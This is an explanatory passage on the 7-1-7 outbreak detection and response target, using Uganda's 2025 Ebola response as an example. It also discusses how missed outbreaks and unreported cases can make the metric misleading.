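The best-known numerical target, set out in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit*, is for countries to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible public health authority within one day and complete the early response within seven days. Resolve to Save Lives, the health organisation that developed the target, reports in *The 7-1-7 target* that one in four countries uses it or is on the way to doing so.

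Uganda used the target to find weaknesses in how it had handled earlier Ebola outbreaks, such as slow laboratory tests and cases missed in private clinics. According to Global Health NOW (2026), the country detected an Ebola outbreak in 2025 in ten days, three days over the target, and began its response within one day.

The target applies to the whole chain of doctors, laboratories and officials, so it can't isolate a detector's contribution. It also doesn't count false alarms or outbreaks that nobody found. Under this target, a country that detected half of its outbreaks within a week and missed the rest would have a perfect record for detection.

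Missing data can make detection look faster than it was. Suppose an outbreak begins on 1 March and officials detect it on 12 March, 11 days later. If the clinic that saw the first patients never reported them, the earliest recorded case might date from 8 March. The official detection time would then be four days, and the country would meet the target because it never received the reports that could have warned it sooner.
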